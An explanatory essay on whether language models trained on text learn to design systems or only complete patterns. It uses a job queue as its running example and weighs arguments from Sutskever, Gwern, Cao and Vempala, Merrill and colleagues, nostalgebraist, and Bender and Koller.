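# Whether language models trained on text learn to design systems, and how to tell emergent capability from pattern completion

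## What the question means: text-only training, system design and latent ability

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their training text describes a large share of what people have built, including engines in patents, programs in manuals, courts in statutes and proofs in journals. People now ask the models to design similar things, and researchers disagree about how the models produce designs that work. Some think a network must model the machines and institutions described in the text to predict it well, and can then use that knowledge in new designs. Others think the model continues familiar patterns without understanding the system. A third group thinks models learn procedures from text and combine them, so what they can design depends on which procedures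 they have learned.

Much of the disagreement comes from the terms "text-only", "pattern" and "emergent". Each has several meanings, and evidence for a claim under one meaning is often irrelevant to the same claim under another.

### How training works

Software first cuts a text into tokens, short chunks such as a common word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. For every position in the text, the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text runs "the worker crashed before it could" and the next token is "finish". If the model gave "finish" a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits, and at one in a thousand about 10. The penalty is $-\log_2 p$, and its average over a text is the loss:

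$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Training changes the network's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower the loss. People design the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the network can do, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a piece on emergence. They don't program in rules of grammar or facts about disk drives.

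Loss also measures how well a model can compress text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains in detail. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a token with predicted probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Researchers often report loss in bits per byte of text to compare models that split text into different tokens. For example, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports 1.24 bits per byte for its model on text from before 1913 and 1.60 on later text.

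The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes it as the stage in which a model acquires knowledge of language and of the world. The Allen Institute for AI published every training stage of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents.

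Post-training comes next. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the total. Post-training matters more than that share suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

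A model can also pick up a task from a few worked examples or an instruction in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. It complicates any claim about what a model "never saw", because the prompt can supply what the training text lacked.

### Three meanings of "trained only on text"

A language model "trained on text" may have learned from prose alone (prose-only) or from prose and program code, since code is text too (prose-and-code). The phrase may also describe a model that has learned only by predicting text, with no images in its data and no reinforcement learning yet (prediction-only).

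The difference between training on prose and training on code matters a lot for a question about design, because a manual describes how a program behaves, whereas source code is the design itself in working detail. Training on code may also help with tasks unrelated to programming. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model with code in its pretraining did better on a set of reasoning tasks than a 13-billion-parameter model without it, although *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reviews studies with conflicting results. Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the model's own attempts, which no existing text can contain.

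Today's strongest models are not text-only in any of these senses. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases of that model, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text including source code, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI also trained the model with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists software code, over a billion images and data from reinforcement learning, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 accepts detailed images as input. For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists code, images, audio, video and reinforcement-learning data. EU law requires these summaries, but they are coarse. None gives the share of code, so outsiders cannot use them to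 work out what each ingredient contributed.

The category of models trained only to predict text is blurry even when all the training details are public. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. OpenAI made some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with its earlier models, and it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. A new network trained only to predict such text would still inherit some of what reinforcement learning had produced.

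So answering the literal question requires specially built models. The cleanest are vintage language models, whose training text stops at a chosen historical date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including patents, scientific journals and case law. That text contains plenty of prose about machines and institutions but no software. They also trained a model with the same architecture on the modern web. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a model with about half as many parameters and compares it with smaller ones whose training text ends as early as 1875.

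These models are weak for reasons that have little to do with being trained on prose. Their training set of 260 billion tokens is under 3 per cent of the size OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and much of the old text comes from bad scans. The chat version of talkie was not trained by prediction alone, because Levine and colleagues tuned it on the judgements of a modern Claude model. Only the base version fits the strict description, apart from some post-1930 text that the filter missed.

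### System design: a queue that must lose no work

System design means choosing parts, their connections and their rules so that the whole meets stated requirements and constraints. A job queue is a good running example because it is small but hard to get right.

When an online shop takes an order, it has to charge the card, email the receipt and notify the warehouse, but these jobs need not finish while the customer waits. The web server sends each job to a queue, and worker machines take jobs from the queue and carry them out. Once the queue has accepted a job, the system must not lose it if any one machine fails.

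The first design choice is where to store jobs, because a queue that keeps them in memory loses them all in a power cut. Data on a disk survives a restart, but the disk can fail, so the "any one machine" requirement means keeping a copy on a second machine. The queue can report "accepted" only after that copy exists, so every order now waits for an extra trip across the network.

The designer must also decide when the queue may delete a job. If the queue deletes a job as soon as a worker takes it, the job is lost if the worker crashes halfway. The worker therefore has to send an acknowledgement after finishing, and the queue keeps the job until the acknowledgement arrives.

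A crashed worker never confirms that its job is done, so the queue needs a time limit after which it gives the job to another worker. But the queue can't tell a slow worker from a crashed one. If the limit is 30 seconds, a job that takes 40 seconds will start a second time on another machine although nothing has failed, while a limit of an hour means that a real crash delays the customer's receipt by an hour.

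Retries therefore create duplicate jobs, and a duplicate here means charging a customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each job an identifier and record which jobs have finished. But a worker can charge the card and crash before it writes the record, so the charge and the record have to happen as one step. That is easy if both are in the same database. If another company handles the charge, it is impossible unless that company also accepts the identifier and ignores repeats. The record must also survive a crash, which depends on how it is stored, and last as long as a retry can still arrive, which depends on the retry rule. The web server has to assign the identifier, because it will resend a job if the queue's "accepted" reply gets lost, and a queue that numbered jobs on arrival would give the repeat a new identifier.

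Someone could design a job queue by taking "acknowledge after finishing" from one article and "number jobs on arrival" from another. Each line would look sensible, but the system would charge some customers twice. Design is a useful test because combining familiar pieces can produce errors like this. The plain version of the task is a poor test because manuals and blog posts often explain such queues, so a correct answer may only be a good copy.

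### Which patterns?

Pattern completion means producing output by continuing regularities from training, and the term covers a wide range. The simplest case is exact recall, where the output repeats a passage from a job queue's manual. Template filling keeps the standard answer but changes the nouns, for example replacing a shop with a hospital and orders with lab results. Reusing a procedure goes further. For example, a model might go through a design step by step, suppose that a machine fails at each step, and check what is left on disk. A model that had seen this check only in texts about databases might apply it to a queue, or to a clinic that passes paper forms between desks. The most general case is an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. Given any queue, it would find every order of crashes and messages that loses a job.

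In arithmetic, we can calculate when there are too many problems for a model to have memorised all the answers. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, so a model could in principle have memorised every product. Ten-digit numbers form about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, millions of times the number of tokens in any training set, so reliable success at multiplying them would rule out a lookup table.

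The evidence often fits both emergent capability and pattern completion. Levine and colleagues gave their 1930 model some example programs in the prompt, including a function that encodes a word by shifting each letter five places, and asked for the function that decodes it. The model copied the line and changed a plus to a minus. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but template filling would produce the same result. A better test would be a cipher that multiplies each letter's position by 3 (modulo 26), because decoding it means multiplying by 9, and changing a sign wouldn't do that.

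Saying that a model has learned "only patterns" therefore doesn't settle whether it can design systems. Long multiplication is a pattern, and so is the check a competent engineer runs on a queue by going through each possible crash. In its notice on model training, Anthropic compares a pretrained model to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" and adds that models identify general patterns and do not store text like a database. Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept that description. The "only patterns" claim becomes informative once the person making it specifies the pattern and the inputs on which it would fail.

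### Emergent and latent abilities

Many people would call a model's ability to design a queue well emergent if nobody had trained it for that directly. CSET points out that by that standard every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the architecture and the learning procedure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability more narrowly, as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Writers usually add that the ability appears abruptly, but researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect changes in the models or the way the abilities are scored.

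Standard examples of emergence blur two meanings of the term, an ability the model was not directly trained for and an ability that appears abruptly as models get larger. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) cites GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training and only above a certain size. The two properties can occur separately, since an ability can improve smoothly with scale without direct training, or appear suddenly even when developers have trained for it for months. Nor can we tell from an abrupt appearance whether a model recalls answers or computes them. Direct training has also become a matter of degree, since a model that has practised on thousands of automatically checked programming tasks has had training fairly close to queue design.

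*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) rejects both usages. It argues that emergence requires a system to reorganise so that a new, often smaller description is enough to predict it, and that a long list of abilities does not show this. A pocket calculator, for example, has many abilities, but engineers built in all of them.

A latent ability is one that a model does not show by default but shows after a stated, limited effort to bring it out. This effort, called elicitation, may include better prompts, examples, tools, repeated attempts or some fine-tuning. For example, Stanford HAI reports that asking for intermediate steps made small models worse at grade-school word problems and sufficiently large ones much better. The effort has to be limited because enough fine-tuning will teach a model nearly anything, including abilities it did not already have. It is harder to decide how much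 a failed attempt counts as evidence against an ability.

### Pass@k

Repeated attempts have their own measure. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is 2 per cent in one attempt, 18 per cent in ten and 87 per cent in a hundred. The formula applies to each problem separately, so putting an average $p$ into it gives wrong answers. If a model solves half the problems in a set with probability 0.04 and never solves the rest, its average $p$ is also 0.02, but its pass@100 is 49 per cent.

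Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and inserting a measured success rate gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. That paper's remedy is to draw $n$ samples, at least $k$ of them, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ includes a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in ten samples and $k = 5$, this gives 0.50, whereas the naive formula gives 0.41. The estimate assumes that the attempts are separate tries at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators for counting each test case within one submission as a fresh attempt.

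A high pass@100 also doesn't measure whether the model can tell which of its attempts are correct. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing has a 94 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in ten tries. Guessing won't produce a working queue, but a model that gets the queue right twice in a hundred tries is useful only to someone who can tell which two are correct.

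## The view that predicting text well requires modelling the systems behind it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He accepted that a language model learns statistics, but said that to compress them it has to understand what about the world produces them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas lead them to write what they do, and he thought a good enough predictor could work these out from the text.

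Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, has a longer version that follows a model's loss downwards through training. The figures are rough, in bits per character:

| Loss | What the model can predict by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3–4 | Spelling, vocabulary, punctuation |
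| under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | Word order, so that sentences start to make sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to write a few sentences that sound human |
| about 0.7 | What people achieve at the same task |

Most of the fall in prediction loss comes from shallow regularities, and the later gains are tiny. Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses 1 bit at that word, or about 0.014 bits per character across the sentence. Describing a man as alive and ten sentences later as dead adds far less than that per character. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest" because he thinks the gap between a model and a person consists of errors like these, in causality, logic and other people's motives.

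Gwern also explains why a network would learn a rule instead of memorising cases. Early in training, a table of memorised sums takes less room than a procedure for addition. But only the table has to grow with every new sum in the data, so with enough varied text the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict. The "strong scaling hypothesis" generalises this to the claim that, once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge freely, training larger networks on more data will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of the data.

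Neither of them numbers the steps or discusses engineering. To reach system design, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Much text is the output of systems. A log comes from a queue and a verdict from a court, and the way the system works makes some continuations likelier than others.
2. After a predictor has exploited the cheap regularities, it can lower its loss further only by tracking the state and rules of those systems.
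3. Training on enough text with a large enough network lowers the loss to the point where this matters, and the network gets there by learning rules.
4. A network that has learned the rules can apply them to systems that nobody has described.
5. It can therefore find a system that meets a stated requirement.

### What the loss rewards: a queue's log

The log of a job queue illustrates the second premise. Suppose the queue has room for 50 unfinished jobs and rejects any request that arrives when it is full. The log has a line for each request, marked "accepted" or "rejected", and a line for each finished job. Over a long period, the queue rejects 20 per cent of requests.

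A predictor that knows only this rate gives "rejected" a probability of 0.2 every time. Its penalty is 2.32 bits for each rejection and 0.32 for each acceptance, which averages

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2-0.8\log_2 0.8\approx 0.72 \text{ bits per outcome.}$$

Rejections come in bunches, since a queue that was full a moment ago is probably still full, so the predictor can do better by using past outcomes. If a rejection has a 60 per cent chance after another rejection and a 10 per cent chance after an acceptance, the overall rate is still 20 per cent, but a predictor that uses only the previous outcome averages 0.57 bits per outcome.

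A predictor can save the other 0.57 bits only by doing something equivalent to counting. If it adds one for each accepted job, subtracts one for each finished job, and predicts a rejection whenever the count is 50, its loss is zero. Training rewards this saving, which over a million requests comes to about 720,000 bits, or 90 kilobytes, compared with the predictor that uses only the rate.

The example depends on what the log contains. If workers' finishing times were missing, no predictor could recover the length exactly, so the lowest possible loss would be above zero. A predictor could also score perfectly on this log without modelling what happens to the jobs in a power cut, because the log doesn't include one.

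### From one token to many

The calculation shows that a predictor can predict text better by tracking a system. It doesn't show whether training on one token at a time produces correct output over a long stretch, where small errors might accumulate. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that it does under certain conditions.

Their proof uses a tool from cryptography. Take a real document, cut it at some point and let the model write the next $k$ tokens. A $k$-token distinguisher is a program that reads the opening and those $k$ tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. For the queue's log, it might output 1 whenever the queue accepts a 51st job. The distinguisher's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over the openings of real documents:

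$$a=\Pr[d=1 \text{ on the model's } k \text{ tokens}]-\Pr[d=1 \text{ on the real } k \text{ tokens}]$$

If the program flags 10 per cent of the model's continuations and never flags a real log, its advantage is 0.1.

Anyone who had such a program could use it to improve the model. Take every possible continuation $s$, with the probability $q(s)$ that the model gives it, shrink the probability of the flagged ones, and rescale so that the total is 1 again:

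$$q'(s)=\frac{q(s)\,e^{-a\,d(s)}}{Z}$$

With an advantage of 0.1, each flagged continuation loses about a tenth of its weight relative to the others. Cao and Vempala prove that applying this reweighting to suitably chosen, non-overlapping blocks of text lowers the loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token, measured with natural logarithms. For $a=0.1$ and $k=20$ that is only 0.000125, but because it is above zero, the loss can still fall whenever a distinguisher works.

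The improved model also has to be a network of reasonable size. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. They construct a slightly larger network that contains the old one and the distinguisher. This network tries out the possible continuations in a scratch copy of its memory and does the reweighting.

In practice nobody has the distinguisher, but the proof removes the need for it by comparing the lowest-loss network of one size with the lowest-loss network of a slightly larger size. If some distinguisher had an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the smaller network, the larger one could include it and have a loss lower by more than $\epsilon^2/4k$. If the loss falls by less than that, no such distinguisher exists. The loss can't keep falling by that much as the size grows, because it starts at a finite value and can't go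 below zero. Choosing the starting size at random from a long enough range gives at least a 90 per cent chance that trying two sizes is enough.

The theorem then guarantees that no distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time can distinguish the model's next $k$ tokens from real ones with an advantage above $\epsilon$. The network's size doesn't depend on the length of the document. It grows in proportion to $k^2(\ell+k)/\epsilon^4$, where $\ell$ is the maximum distinguisher size. In Cao and Vempala's example, the training text consists of correct mathematical derivations. If a small network can check a derivation, a model with minimal loss will almost always write correct derivations of up to $k$ tokens.

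This is good support for the step from prediction to structure, but the conditions matter:

- The proof covers recurrent networks, whereas the leading language models use transformers, a different architecture.
- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. Real training makes small adjustments and stops somewhere. Cao and Vempala also leave open how much text the method needs.
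- "Polynomial" can still be enormous. For a 2,000-token design and $\epsilon=0.1$, the expression $k^3/\epsilon^4$ is already $8\times10^{13}$, before any constant factor. The running time can be exponential in $k$.
- The average covers openings from the training distribution. A request for a kind of queue that nobody has described has almost no weight in it, so a model could fail every such request and still satisfy the theorem.

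The guarantee also covers only the output, which a network could produce without anything that deserves to be called understanding. Researchers therefore look inside models such as Othello-GPT, which was trained on records of the board game Othello.

Cao and Vempala illustrate a limit with prompts such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone can easily write such a text by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first, but completing the prompt requires factoring the number. Cao and Vempala assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm can factor products of two large random primes. If so, a model that runs efficiently must fail once the numbers are long enough, although a simple program can detect the failure by multiplying the model's proposed factors. The theorem holds only because it allows the network an exponential running time.

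The same can be true of design. Checking that a queue never loses a job may be much easier than finding a queue that never does, and an article that presents a finished design usually leaves out the search that produced it.

### Meaning in the probabilities of sentences

Most text reflects the world more loosely than a queue's log reflects the queue's rule, and some critics deny that a model could learn meaning from text alone. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, respond with a proof about one part of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". The proof shows that perfect sentence probabilities alone would be enough to work out which sentences entail which, provided that speakers behave in certain ways.

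Their simplest speaker picks at random among the sentences he or she believes. Suppose such speakers have just said $x$, "I have two cats". They all believe both $x$ and "I have a cat", so they are equally likely to say either one next. "I have an orange cat" is less likely, because only some of them believe it. In general, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy)=p(xx)$, where $xy$ means $x$ followed by $y$.

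Real people don't talk like this, so the paper moves to "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice. They prefer sentences that give the listener new information, and they avoid long or complicated ones. For them, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. Each side compares carrying on with $y$ to stopping. The two sides are equal when saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice.

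The result in "Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model" depends on the model being ideal, meaning that it matches the true probabilities of the text exactly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would be enough for four-word sentences with about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would need about $10^{17}$, or ten million times as many, so a model would have to generalise to manage with less data. The paper's formula for entailment also uses the probability of someone saying the same sentence twice in a row, which is so rare that a model could estimate it badly with almost no effect on its loss. The method worked better than chance in the paper's experiments, which used a toy language with seven utterances and simulated Gricean speakers.

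Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The score separated entailed sentences from others, well above chance on broad collections of sentence pairs, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow, although Gricean speakers should avoid them. The likely reason is that people restate things to summarise or explain. In books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most about once in 20,000.

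On the broad collections, models with a lower loss also did better on the flipped test, as Sutskever's argument would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study's baseline controlled for length, but a sentence that follows from another also tends to reuse its words, so a model that had only learned which words go together might get part of the same result. The two papers establish that the probabilities of text carry traces of meaning. The theory of how people write was wrong about which traces to look for, and only the test on real models revealed this.

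### The last sliver of loss

Even if a perfect predictor of text would need to understand everything, a real model might never get close. Gwern shared this worry before GPT-3. The argument felt "too much like a magic trick", since many methods achieve intelligence in theory and would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason might take more text than exists. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, because it could pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt after a fall in loss that Gwern put at about half. (The figure seems to compare GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats, a unit worth 1.44 bits. In the same unit the fall is closer to a quarter, which if anything helps Gwern's case.)

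The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) argues in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft, that we don't know how much ability a model gains with each drop in loss that developers can achieve in practice. He agrees with enthusiasts that the loss will keep falling as developers add data and computing power. He also agrees that it might fall all the way to the randomness that no predictor can remove, and that a model that got there would have a large share of human abilities. But the abilities people care about might all appear only with the last drop in loss, a difference too small to tell from sampling noise.

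This could happen with the queue's log. If outcomes like "rejected" make up one token in ten million of the training text, a model that learns to count jobs lowers its average loss by 0.00000007 bits, which is too little to see on a graph. But a training set of ten trillion tokens would contain a million such outcomes, and the total saving would be the same 720,000 bits as before. Whether training picks up a signal this steady but sparse is an empirical question that can't be settled by arguments about the ideal predictor. Gwern later conceded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that models memorise a huge number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps only rarely.

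Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied in the comments that many tasks need a long run of correct steps, so a small gain at each step can decide whether the whole task succeeds. If a task takes 100 tokens and the model gets each one acceptably right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent. At 99 per cent per token the figure is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent lowers the loss by only about 0.013 bits per token. A small reduction in loss can therefore matter a great deal, at least for tasks like designing a job queue, where one bad choice ruins the design.

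nostalgebraist accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that it helps only when larger models happen to move a task through that range. The deeper disagreement was about what lowers the loss in the first place. A file-compression program can shrink a treatise on algebraic geometry without any grasp of geometry. In the same way, nostalgebraist suggested, a model might store a vast amount of text in compressed form and answer by averaging over whatever the prompt resembles. Its loss would keep falling for a long time with little abstract reasoning behind it.

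Janus and nostalgebraist drew different conclusions from one small experiment with GPT-3. The model sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 per cent of the time when janus described the task in plain English, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like Python documentation. Janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but often failed to use the ability. Nostalgebraist took the dependence on wording as a sign that the model was averaging over remembered programming tutorials and had no sorting procedure. The three results fit both interpretations. In the longer discussion on LessWrong, janus said they really disagreed about how far compressed memorisation would extrapolate as people asked for harder deductions.

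nostalgebraist also forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That was wrong about today's models. But developers now train their models with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so the failed forecast doesn't prove that falling loss was what made the difference.

### From predicting designs to making them

In the interview, Patel suggested that a model trained to predict people could at best match them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that you can ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that a network that has learned why ordinary people act as they do could extrapolate to how such a person would act, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

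Part of this is easy to believe for the queue. Design means finding a system that meets a requirement, and predicting the log each candidate system would produce can help with that. Suppose the queue must reject fewer than 1 per cent of requests in the busiest hour. A predictor that tracks the queue's length could replay that hour with room for 50, 100 and 200 jobs, and pick the smallest queue that meets the requirement.

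A network that predicts text about a system can use what it learned to design new ones only if it learned the system's rules in a form that it can vary. If every queue in the training text had room for exactly 50 jobs, "reject at 50" and "reject when full" would give identical predictions and identical loss, but they would give different predictions for a queue with room for 200. Logs from queues of many sizes would distinguish the two rules. The step from prediction to new designs therefore depends on how varied the training text is, and we can't tell from the loss on familiar text whether it was varied enough.

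A good predictor also has to reproduce bad designs. nostalgebraist observed that much of language modelling consists of working out what mistakes the writer is likely to make, and then making them. If someone who has forgotten about duplicate jobs writes the first half of a forum post, the best prediction of the rest is a queue that charges customers twice. A poor design from a model trained only to predict is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't produce a better one. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce good designs by default.

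Sutskever's imaginary expert is meant to solve this, and a prompt that describes a very careful engineer may well produce better work. But the imaginary expert is better than any engineer in the training text and has written nothing, so training has never corrected a wrong guess about what that person would write. Cao and Vempala's guarantee doesn't cover such a prompt either. Sutskever's extrapolation might still succeed, but that depends on how networks generalise, and the prediction argument alone doesn't establish how likely it is.

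The factoring example also raises a practical difficulty, because a model that writes a design from start to finish may have to commit to a storage method in the first paragraph, before it has considered what happens when a machine fails. Sutskever also said in the same interview that models were bad at reasoning silently but quite good at it when they could think out loud. A model that writes out its working can try a design, notice that a crash would lose a job, and start again. Its success then depends on how well it searches and checks, as well as how well it predicts.

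## The view that language models complete patterns without understanding systems

The prediction argument assumes that text carries enough traces of a system for a model to reconstruct it. But in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means.

"Climbing towards NLU" defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language, such as a window that should be open or the balance of a bank account. Understanding is recovering that intention from the expression. Under these definitions, training text contains expressions but not the intentions behind them.

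### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English and never sees the islands taps the cable. It is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus couldn't pick a coconut or a rope out of a pile of objects, so it can't build the catapult. It may have noticed that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, which B tended to answer with praise. So it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she assumes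 the writer understood her. Finally, a bear chases A. She has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate one of two islanders by intercepting their messages to each other. The example closest to system design is the one in which the other islander asks for ways to improve a coconut catapult. Improving it would require knowing how rope stretches or what a coconut weighs, which the islanders never had a reason to write down. Bender and Koller add that people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so an octopus that only matched messages to replies would have to memorise infinitely many pairs.

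In Bender and Koller's second example, a language model is trained on all the valid Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The test is to predict what a program will print. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, but say the unfairness illustrates their argument, since source code alone doesn't include what happens when a machine runs it.

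When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2 in 2019, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat models give sensible advice about bears and can often work out what a short program prints. Their training text also differs from what the octopus read, which was messages between two people who could both see coconuts and so never had to explain them. The web is full of text written for readers who have never seen the thing described, including physics textbooks, building plans and accident reports. This is a difference in the kind of text, so Bender and Koller's reply that the quantity of text makes no difference doesn't address it.

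The blog post *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) gives a related reply, drawn from work by Steve Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For example, "postage stamp" relates to payment, and words like "justice" have no object to refer to. A job queue seems closer to justice than to a physical object in this respect, because nearly everything there is to know about an acknowledgement is how it relates to jobs, crashes and retries. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the positions in this debate partly by whether they credit models with inferential semantics (roughly, what follows from what) or referential semantics (what words pick out in the world). Designing a queue on paper mostly requires inferential semantics.

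The argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, for example by pairing text with photographs or labelling which sentences follow from which. Developers now train the leading models on images, human judgements and checked answers, so the paper gives no reason to expect these models to fail, and their success doesn't refute it.

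The view is harder to test if its holders can respond to a model's success at a task by saying that the task didn't require understanding. Bender and Koller consider the possibility that software trained only on separate texts in two languages could learn to translate as well as software trained on translations. They write that this would seem to contradict them, but that one could also conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could likewise argue that if the octopus did improve the catapult, then improving catapults never required understanding. The view is useful for the question of design only if its holders name designs that a pattern completer would get wrong.

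### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the view its slogan by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random). It describes a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that the text looks coherent because people interpret language by guessing what the writer believes and intends, even when there is no writer.

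This is a good warning for anyone reviewing a design. An engineer who reads "the worker charges the card and records the job as finished" may assume that both must happen in one step, and then think the document said so. A queue built from the document as written will charge some customers twice.

Critics at the time also had evidence that high scores did not always reflect understanding. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, an early Google language model. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but it fell to chance when Niven and Kao added a version of each question with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. McCoy and colleagues studied a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples where shared words pointed to the wrong answer, BERT scored significantly below chance, which suggests that it was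 consistently applying a wrong rule. These results may not apply to current models, but they show that a model can pass a test of understanding without doing what the test's designers intended.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also claim that a model's text has no "model of the world" behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason is relevant to whether the model has intentions or any idea of its reader, but not to whether it tracks a system. For example, a queue's log has no listener either, yet a model trained to predict the log can lower its loss by counting the jobs.

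Bender still holds this view. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite benchmarks. She considers these claims unsupported without a theory of how the system gets right answers more often than chance. She attributes apparent reasoning to testers misreading a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. In a lecture described in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she went further and said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance".

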